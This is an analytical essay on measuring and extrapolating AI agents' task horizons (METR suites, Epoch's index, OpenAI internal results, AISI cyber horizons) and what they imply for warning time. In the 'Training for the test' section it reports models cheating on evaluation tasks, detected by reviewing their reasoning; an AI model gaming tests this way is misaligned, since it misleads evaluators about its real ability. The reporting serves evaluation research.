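The November result, a working week, falls between her two forecasts. It is about her original 80th percentile, so the January median was too low, as she said. It is also less than half of her revised guess, with little of the year left. The comparison is imperfect because she was thinking of tasks like those in METR's older suite, and TH2 includes more open-ended work. But it suggests that, after first relying too much on the long-run average, she may have read too much into one strong model.

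The trend's accuracy depends largely on which period the forecaster extrapolates from. Starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in late November 2025, the long-run doubling time of 196 days predicts a 40-hour horizon in June 2027. The 131-day doubling time measured since 2023 predicts it in December 2026, and the 89-day doubling time measured since 2024 predicts it in August 2026. METR reported a 40-hour horizon in November 2026. A government that had planned around the long-run rate would have expected it seven months too late, an error longer than the entire warning time in many imaginable cases. All three rates were available in January 2026, and nothing in the data showed which one would hold.

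These tests concern performance on METR's kind of task, and a trend that predicts the next benchmark result well can still be a poor guide to useful work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data on real work at OpenAI and Google with horizons that people had extrapolated from METR's chart and a broader index of benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

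### Where the scale may stop working

Extending the trend to months or years assumes that tasks of that length are still single pieces of work, which Cotra doubts. An hour of debugging has to be done by one person, but a month-long software project is easier to divide, and a project that takes years of labour almost always has parts that different people can work on at once. She thinks few tasks are intrinsically a year long, though a mathematician's work on one hard conjecture might be.

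If large projects are mostly made up of smaller ones, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to take on projects of any size. Some agents would divide up the work and keep records while others carried out the pieces. The horizon would then grow from weeks to years much faster than the doubling rate implies. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would take, which would exclude the extra time a task takes only because one person is doing it.

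Greenblatt reached a related conclusion by considering human skills. He thinks people use much the same abilities on tasks of a few months as on tasks of a few years, but that the skills for a day's or a week's work are not enough for tasks of several months. An agent with the abilities for months-long tasks could therefore progress quickly to years-long ones. He expected this to matter mainly after agents reached 80% reliability on month-long tasks, and thought horizons would mean little beyond that point. Cotra doubts that dividing up projects will fully work. She suggests that splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might itself be a two-month task.

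## How much does the trend depend on the chosen tasks?

The choice of tasks strongly affects a model's horizon but has less effect on the doubling time. The doubling time depends on the ratio between horizons, so an error changes it only if it affects early and late models by different factors. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6's was about 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.5 months. If METR had overestimated the later horizon by a factor of two but measured the earlier one correctly, the real growth would be 6.7 doublings and the doubling time 5.2 months.

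The same error matters much more over a short period. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025, and Opus 4.6's was estimated at 12 hours two and a half months later, so horizons apparently more than doubled. If the 12 hours were really six, most of that gain would disappear. Anyone looking for a bend in the trend has to rely on such comparisons between the last few models.

### What changed with TH1.1

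When METR expanded its original suite from 170 tasks to the 228 of TH1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised the definitions or human times of 53 others. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more went up from 14 to 31. The additions all came from the HCAST collection, and the removals and revisions mostly dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors and easy opportunities to cheat. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, including these:

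| Model | Original suite | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

On the new task suite, TH1.1, the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, which made growth look faster. GPT-5's horizon was 26 times that of the first GPT-4 on the original suite, which implies a doubling every 6.2 months. On TH1.1 it was 61 times as long, which implies a doubling every 4.9 months. This is why METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, even though both estimates drew on largely the same models. A government that compared the two published figures without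 knowing about the new tasks could have mistaken the difference for a real acceleration.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, but the effect was small and mixed. On the old tasks, the new software raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 to 164 minutes and lowered o3's from 94 to 78. METR attributes most of the changes in the table to the new tasks and to chance. It had no rigid rule for selecting the new tasks, so it thinks they probably differ slightly in difficulty from the original ones.

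The way METR creates tasks could also bias the trend. In its January note on the limits of the measure, METR says it mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage within one or two years. If designers pick long tasks that suit AI unusually well, measured horizons will grow too quickly once models reach those tasks. METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models but acknowledges that some selection bias is possible.

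The larger suite made the estimates more precise. With TH1.1, the upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

### TH2 and other benchmarks

According to Newsroom America, METR's newer suite, TH2, includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues, who presented the results, acknowledge in their title that the relevant capabilities are "getting harder to measure". One obstacle is the cost of timing people. METR paid the people who timed the HCAST tasks $50–100 an hour plus bonuses. At that rate, having four people spend a 40-hour week on one task would cost $8,000–16,000 before bonuses. Estimating task lengths is much cheaper, but a week-long horizon based on them can only be as accurate as the estimates.

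Horizons from other benchmarks differ more in length than in growth rate. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, horizons in early 2026 were almost four times as long as METR's but doubled at a similar rate, about every five months. METR measured a doubling time of under three months on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs with estimates of how long each would take a human. Horizons in mathematics were close to those for software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model operates a computer by sight.

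Nathan Witkin, who wrote *Against the METR graph*, does not accept such comparisons as independent confirmation. In a reply to a reader at Transformer, he points out that many of the other benchmarks use annotators' guesses instead of measured human times, and that their tasks are similarly artificial. Agreement between benchmarks makes it unlikely that the trend comes from a peculiarity of METR's suite, but it cannot rule out a flaw they all share.

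### How reliable are the human times?

METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are imprecise, even for the tasks it has timed. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four.

Random errors of this kind make the longest tasks look longer than they are. If two tasks each take eight hours, but experts estimate four hours for the first and 16 for the second, the second appears among the hardest in the suite, and a model that completes it gets credit for a 16-hour task. When METR capped every task at eight hours, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10–15%. METR also tried adding more random error to the human times, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to a suite with no error. This suggested that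 removing the error would lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40%, although METR considers the result very uncertain. Horizons of models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis showed that leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect, so it is unclear whether METR's horizons are too long or too short overall. The reanalysis also accounted for the uncertainty from having only a few timings per task and from tasks that nobody completed. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14% but changed the doubling time little.

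Witkin is much more pessimistic. In his essay for Transformer, he objects that METR recruited its 140 engineers mainly through its staff's professional contacts, got only about three successful timings per task, and paid people by the hour. Only the fastest person on each task received the bonus for speed, so he thinks most participants earned more by working slowly. He also argues that METR's confidence intervals don't reflect any of these problems, because METR calculates the intervals as if the human times were exact.

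Defenders of the chart usually reply that inflated human times would leave the doubling time unchanged. Witkin answers that the inflation may be worse for long tasks, where the right expertise could save the most time. To show that expertise matters, he cites METR's finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to complete tasks on METR's own code.

If the right experts would be no faster on the short tasks that set GPT-4's horizon, but five times faster on those that set Opus 4.6's, a rough calculation puts the doubling time between the two models at 6.5 months instead of 4.5. If they would be 18 times faster on the Opus 4.6 tasks, the doubling time would be about ten months. So if Witkin is right, the trend could be much slower, but even in this extreme case, a ten-month doubling time means horizons grow more than tenfold in three years.

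There are also reasons to doubt that the inflation is concentrated in long tasks. The maintainers of METR's code had a large advantage even on a five-minute repair, so expertise can save a lot of time on short tasks too. METR watched 50 recordings of people at work and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Subtracting this overhead would shorten the older models' horizons and make growth look faster.

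Stronger people may have timed the harder tasks, which would have the same effect. If they were twice as fast as the people who timed the easy tasks, the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 would be 4.0 months. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data needed to do so.

METR's main defence is that its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with length would have little effect on the doubling time. This argument is strong for the trend since 2019 but weaker for the recent acceleration, which depends on a much smaller range of lengths. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the measured acceleration in 2025.

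### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In the simpler of their two models, the chance of success is

*logit p = α − β · f(log₂ t)*

where *f* is a curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. All the systems share the same *f* and the same slope *β*, and only the ability *α* differs between them. METR's formula is the special case in which *f* is a straight line and each system has its own slope. Their second model also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Both models predicted results they had not been fitted to better than the straight-line version did.

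Suppose each doubling of human time normally adds one unit of difficulty, but only a tenth of a unit in the reported flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 2 to 30 minutes takes about four doublings, so a model needs to improve by only about 0.4 units to cover that range. The same improvement would then take it from 30 minutes to only about 40.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their models do not use the release dates. But nobody knows whether the difficulty curve has another flat stretch among tasks that take weeks. If it does, a small improvement could carry a model across it, and the chart would show a sudden acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing the difficulty curve with the horizons, especially as suites expand to longer tasks. That would help observers tell such a jump from a real change of pace.

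Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of heat anywhere on the scale. Whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" thus depends partly on the chosen measure. A steady doubling time in task horizons therefore does not establish steady progress in whatever ability would matter in a conflict.

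Human time can also be unrelated to how difficult a task is for models. When OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, their success rate did not correlate with the price of a job, which should be a reasonable proxy for the hours an engineer would need. METR mentions this result in its January note but does not explain it.

The success threshold raises a separate problem, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore compares models with the human success rate at each task length instead of a fixed 50%. It argues that METR's trend understates progress towards human-level performance, and projects that models will reach that level around 2026–2027. METR gives these human success rates little weight because its participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks.

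### How much depends on the fitted curve?

The choice of fitted curve affects estimates most for the strongest models, because few tasks are hard enough to show where their success rate falls. In March 2026, METR corrected its fitting program, which reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12. In its note on the correction, METR also tested other ways of analysing the data, some of which made a larger difference.

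Oddly, failing easy tasks can raise a model's estimated 50% horizon. METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Fitting those failures flattens the curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

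| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Original fit | about 14.5 hours |
| Corrected fit | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5.3 hours |

The highest figure is 2.7 times the lowest, a difference of about six months of progress at the post-2023 rate on TH1.1. The model's 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans nearly 16 months of progress at that rate. METR concludes that the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of statistical method. It also found that giving every model the same slope predicted unseen results best, so estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

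These adjustments affect the doubling time less than the horizon itself. Reducing Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 5.3 hours lengthens the average doubling time since GPT-4 from 4.5 months to 5.3 months. But the adjusted horizon is almost the same as the one METR originally reported for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 would need the same adjustments for a fair comparison, but this still shows that the newest point on the chart is weak evidence by itself.

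### Training for the test

A developer can lengthen a model's horizon by training it on the kinds of tasks that METR uses. The blogger shash42 made this criticism in *How to game the METR plot* (2025). In 2025, the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, and METR's original suite had just 14 tasks in that range. HCAST's published task descriptions show that many tasks of about this length are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering problems. A developer could buy or generate similar problems for training, and might do so for commercial reasons without thinking of METR.

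With so few tasks, each one can noticeably change the measured horizon. If the horizon roughly marks how far a model can get up a list of tasks ordered by length, and 14 tasks span two doublings, then solving seven more would double it. Having few tasks at some lengths also matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. shash42 attributes this to the model failing every task between two and four hours. There were only six of these, mostly cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model in hacking.

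shash42 also suspected that the logistic curve itself produces the exponential trend, since fitting one to each model's overall score alone was enough to reproduce it. A METR employee replied in a personal capacity that many other curves give the same trend. Another commenter noted that the trend depends on when models solve additional tasks, which no curve can determine in advance.

A third commenter thought the suspicion really came from the logarithmic scale. If a suite has about the same number of tasks in each doubling of length, then solving a constant number of extra tasks each month makes the horizon grow exponentially. This growth is real, because the longer tasks do take people longer. But steady gains on an ordinary benchmark and exponential growth in horizons can be two descriptions of the same progress.

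Models might also have seen the tasks themselves. Witkin identified 35 of the HCAST task families in the original suite and found public solutions for 11 of them and public tasks without solutions for another ten. METR counts 34 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 as public. When it recalculated the horizons without them, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%.

Opus 4.6 was the exception, with a drop of 40%. Almost all of its advantage on the public tasks came from RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research problems. On one of these, its success rate was 100%, compared with zero for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench problems. METR suspects instead that Opus 4.6 is good at optimisation problems. If so, the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter.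 Removing public tasks doesn't answer shash42's criticism, though, because a developer can train on a topic without having seen the task.

Cheating is a more serious source of error for recent models. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success rather than failure raises its 50% horizon by more than 4.5 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the post-2023 rate.

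This error also doesn't cancel out of the doubling time, because some models cheat much more than others. Counting cheating as failure may understate a model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Cheating that reviewers miss overstates it. A change in how often models cheat, or in how often METR catches them, could therefore look like a bend in the trend.

### A cross-check without human times

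Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score without using human times. It relies on item-response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that can compare students who took different examinations. The index models the score *s* of a model on a benchmark as

*logit s = a · (C − D)*

- *C* is the model's capability.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
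- *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones.

For two benchmarks with *a* = 0.1, the formula predicts that a model with a capability of 150 will score 73% if the benchmark's difficulty is 140 and 27% if it is 160. In practice, Epoch AI knows only the scores and estimates the capabilities, the difficulties and *a* from them. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests. New benchmarks can therefore replace those on which the best models score close to the maximum.

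The index is a useful check because errors in METR's human times cannot affect it. If horizons suddenly grew faster and the index did not, a flaw in METR's suite would be a plausible explanation. However, as Nguyen and Fithian note, the index is harder to interpret. A person who has never seen the tasks can understand a horizon of 12 hours, but would need other models' scores to make sense of a capability of 150. Converting the index into hours requires METR's data, which brings back the problems with human times.

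The index also depends on which benchmarks and results go into it. In February 2026, an extended version of the index predicted a longer horizon for Opus 4.6 than for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores changed the estimated difficulty of two benchmarks and reversed the order. Developers can influence such estimates by publishing only their best scores. The index also cannot correct for a general emphasis on coding and mathematics. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found in those fields may not extend to work that is harder to check.

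## Does progress on software tasks carry over to messier work?

Agents are improving at both software tasks and messier work, meaning tasks with vague instructions, missing context, or results that no program can check. They are much less capable at the messier work, and the evidence is inconclusive about whether the gap is widening. If the gap stays constant, the software trend predicts other abilities with a delay, but if it widens, the trend becomes a steadily worse predictor of them.

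### Why tests and training favour the same tasks

METR relies on automatic scoring because a single evaluation takes about 1,000 runs. If a person spent half an hour judging each run, one evaluation would require 500 hours of expert work, and the experts might disagree. METR acknowledges that the resulting tasks are much "cleaner" than real economically valuable labour. Naam considers this a selection bias that keeps the messiness of real work out of benchmarks.

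Reinforcement learning also requires judging whether each attempt succeeded, which is hard outside fields such as coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. To train a model on such choices, a laboratory might have to pursue each direction for months, and a disappointing result could still come from bad luck or poor execution rather than a bad choice.

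The easiest tasks to train on are therefore also the easiest to test, even if no developer is trying to do well on METR's suite. Some of what a model learns from them should be useful elsewhere. An agent that has learned to notice a failed step and try another approach can do the same while planning a conference. But it has had little practice recognising a failed step when nothing reports an error.

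### Horizons in other fields

In July 2025, METR compared horizons across several fields and found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths. Horizons for operating a computer by sight, for example, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. Computer-use horizons will take three to four years to reach the length software horizons had then if they double every seven months, or 19 to 24 months if they double every 3.6 months. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

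These results suggest that growth carries over from one subject to another. They are weaker evidence that it carries over to work that is hard to check, because benchmarks in mathematics and computer use also have definite answers. For example, a program can check whether an agent has changed the right setting on a computer.

In follow-up work on scoring, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A program can pass every test and still be unusable if, for example, it lacks documentation or duplicates code that the project already has. This comparison is close to like-for-like, since the main difference is the standard of success. Agents also did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original suite. However, both findings concern the level of ability, which could be lower on messier work and still grow just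 as fast.

### Tasks that need judgment

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks that require judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. One was to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own work. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models have nevertheless improved at this task. A year earlier they were "clearly below the bar", whereas METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", though a design can apparently clear that bar without being worth using.

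In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had also used a set of rated conceptual arguments, called LMCA, in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. Human ratings make such a task partly checkable, but a model that agrees perfectly with the raters has only matched them, so the task cannot be used to detect judgment better than theirs.

A model can do very well on verifiable tasks and still make poor decisions elsewhere. Claude Mythos 5 did very well on METR's hardest software tasks, but on a more open-ended research task, METR saw it choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information. It also occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult software tasks.

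METR cannot yet estimate a doubling time for judgment, because it has only a few tasks that test it and most human times in the new suite are estimates. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" a bar in one year is progress, but it cannot be converted into doublings. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review, as Faisal reports, that tasks relying heavily on judgment are much harder to study "and especially to quantify". Even METR's view of the newest models depends largely on verifiable work. Its conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step forward rested mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

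### Complete pieces of professional work

Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, which includes research and data analysis. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Graders marked the work by hand, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

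All six models faced the same tasks and the same standard, so their results can be compared directly. The results also show that models with nearly equal benchmark scores can differ considerably at work. However, they do not provide a task horizon, and a model that fell short of one research organisation's standard may still have done a large part of the job.

The models' mistakes may be more informative than their scores. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with that preference will struggle to improve its drafts without help, because it does not recognise their flaws.

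Mollick (2026) describes a similar problem in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He thinks the resulting website would have taken people months, and he found no major errors when he checked it. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game. The model also confidently explained the rhythm and wording of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. Each correction took minutes, but Mollick had to ask for it. He is unsure whether the model's taste or his instructions were at fault.

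Whether this counts as success on a months-long task depends on whether a person is allowed to comment on the drafts. The agent produced something Mollick admired after he made a few comments, but without them it would have delivered the joyless version. A pass-or-fail score doesn't capture this difference, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much work to hand over.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

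OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post subtitled "The view inside OpenAI", describes how the company measures agents' success on tasks from its own researchers. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge the outcomes, groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome. In November it published a sequel under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the new estimates of how often agents finished tasks without human intervention:

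| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed what they assign to agents, and this alone could have a large effect on the success rate. If agents completed 60% of well-defined tasks and 10% of vague ones, and never improved, raising the share of well-defined tasks from 26% to 72% would still double the overall success rate, from 23% to 46%.

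The choice of tasks could also hide improvement. In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. If those tasks were also harder than others of the same length, the agents improved more than the table shows. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced.

Counting only unaided successes is a strict standard. In the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Some of those tasks would probably have failed without help, but in others the help may only have saved time on work the agent would eventually have finished.

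Success also varied greatly by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of tasks to monitor training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks to write code for running finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the second result as a weakness in core software engineering. A lack of automatic checks cannot fully explain the low success rate, since a program can test such code for speed and correct output. Software work inside a company can evidently be much harder for agents than benchmark software tasks.

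OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the tasks that were about three hours long, though not all of the agents ran on GPT-6 Astra. METR's results suggest a much higher success rate. Astra's 50% horizon on TH2 is about 40 hours, and if its success curve were as steep as the one fitted earlier for GPT-5, it would complete nearly nine in ten three-hour tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on the more verifiable ones in METR's original suite.

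### Naam's critique

Naam, an author and investor, expressed this gap as the ratio of a model's 80% horizon on benchmarks to its 80% horizon on real work. According to Faisal, Naam put the real-work horizon at about nine minutes for Google's model and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI's. The Google data come from the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons by converting the models' scores on the capabilities index to METR's scale. The factors of 41 and 33 given earlier imply benchmark horizons of about six hours for Google's model and nine hours for OpenAI's.

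He also gives much higher ratios for 1 September, 177 for Google and 133 for OpenAI. These are less meaningful because they compare each company's internal horizon with an estimate for the best models of the time, not for the same model. That estimate, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, also looks too long. For earlier models, the 80% horizon was between 18% and 36% of the 50% horizon. Applying those percentages to GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours gives 7 to 14 hours. The nine hours used to calculate the ratio of 33 falls within this range, so that ratio is more credible.

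Naam further argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The picture changes at lower success rates. METR's logistic formula can turn OpenAI's figures for March and October into rough horizons, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two groups of tasks on a logarithmic scale:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
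|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |

Horizons on OpenAI's internal work grew almost as fast as METR's benchmark trend at a 35% success rate, but hardly grew at 80%. The 80% figures are the least reliable because they extrapolate the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those in OpenAI's shorter group. The October figure matches the 16 minutes that Faisal reports, but two success rates determine each curve exactly, so the data can't confirm its shape. The gap between benchmark and internal horizons also depends on the success rate. At 50%, GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon on TH2 is about 18 times OpenAI's internal horizon, compared with Naam's factor of 33 at 80%.

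### Replies to Naam

One reply is that some of the tasks people delegate are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in another team's system, or to find an effect that does not exist. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but employees often discover that a task is impossible only after somebody has tried it. If a fifth of tasks are impossible at every task length, a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time, and any weaker agent has no 80% horizon.

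If one fifth of the tasks were impossible, leaving them out would raise the October success rates from 46% to 57.5% and from 35% to about 44%. The 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 44, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to 12-fold. Impossible tasks would also help explain why the 80% horizon has grown so slowly, since better models cannot complete them either. The one-fifth share is only an illustration, and the true share could be much smaller.

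Converting index scores into horizons is another source of error, because the capabilities index covers mathematics as well as software, and a model can be better at one than the other. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, so the overall score may overstate its software horizon. But the gap between Astra's overall and software scores is two points, only half the difference between Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 162. An error of that size is unlikely to account for a factor of 33, or about five doublings.

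Differences in how METR and OpenAI define human time could matter more. METR's times are for people who are new to a project. OpenAI's September post describes its scale only as the estimated time a human would take. If that means a researcher who already knows the code, a two-hour task at OpenAI would be longer on METR's scale. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. A difference that large would reduce Naam's factor of 33 to between 2 and 7. Together with a substantial share of impossible tasks, it could account for most of the gap. Ordinary errors in the human times would not be enough, since the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered would still leave a 14-fold gap.

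Other biases make the gap look smaller than it is. Researchers are more likely to delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage, and OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which may be among the messiest. Naam's lower ratios compare results for the same model, but the tasks, time scale and definition of success all differ. His figures are good evidence that a benchmark horizon does not describe what an agent can do unaided at work, but poor evidence that the true factor is 33 rather than, say, 5.

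Finally, Anthropic may be ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little if any data from Anthropic because the company has not published comparable figures, which he criticises. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does not make up for the missing figures, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

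Anthropic's lead in Epoch AI's test gives this reply some support. Even Fable 5.2 did not meet the employee standard, though a stronger internal model might. A lead for Anthropic would mean that the best agents can do more real work than figures from OpenAI and Google suggest, but it would not explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse at work than on benchmarks.

### What the gap means for warning time

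A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on real work double every 3.6 months, they will reach the current benchmark level in about 18 months. If they double every five months, as OpenAI's 50% horizons imply, they will take just over two years. If they double every 19 months, as its 80% horizons imply, they will take about eight years. Someone who uses the software trend to predict when agents will do messy work reliably could therefore pick a date several years too early.

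How much this carryover matters depends on the route to decisive capability. An attacker can test a software exploit on a copy of the target, so a laboratory can train and measure much of that skill with automatic checks. A plan to force a rival government to concede through a blockade cannot be tested this way. Its success depends on how particular people respond to pressure, and planners may not learn whether they judged this correctly until the crisis is over. The software trend is therefore more likely to be a useful early signal of skill at developing exploits than of skill at planning blockades.

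## What do horizons in cyber operations and other security fields show?

Cybersecurity is the only field of direct military interest with a published series of task horizons. These horizons measure a more relevant ability than METR's general software horizon does, but they have not given earlier warning, because the cyber suites contain few long tasks and the strongest models can already do nearly all of them.

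### Cyber horizons and their revisions

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a suite of self-contained tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The study focuses on the 80% horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

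In June 2025, Sean Peters applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports that the best models in that study had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and lists single attempts among the study's limitations. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, later published a larger study with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the doubling times from the Lyptus study. According to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, the two strongest models in the Lyptus study had horizons of 3.1 hours (GPT-5.3 Codex) and 3.2 hours (Claude Opus 4.6).

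| Estimate | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | – | about 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | – | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 50% | since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 50% | since 2024 | 5.7 months |

AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell by almost half in three months. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range shows that the estimate does not depend on a single release, though it is not a confidence interval. The estimate is close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates from METR's 80% horizons for the same period, so cyber ability seems to have grown at about the same pace as software ability in general.

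The horizons themselves are much less certain. If Peters's six minutes had doubled every five months, the best models would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026. Lyptus's figures for models released that month are ten times as long, and much of the difference probably comes from changes in method. According to AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a larger token budget raised one model's 50% horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which equals ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus reports. A state preparing an attack could spend far more than a research group running a test, so a horizon measured on a small budget may understate what that state can already do.

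AISI keeps its token limit low so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for these six.

### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and its security abilities prompted international warnings. The main measurements before and after the announcement were:

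| Date | Measurement |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | AISI estimates that cyber horizons double every 8 months |
| February 2026 | AISI revises this internally to 4.7 months |
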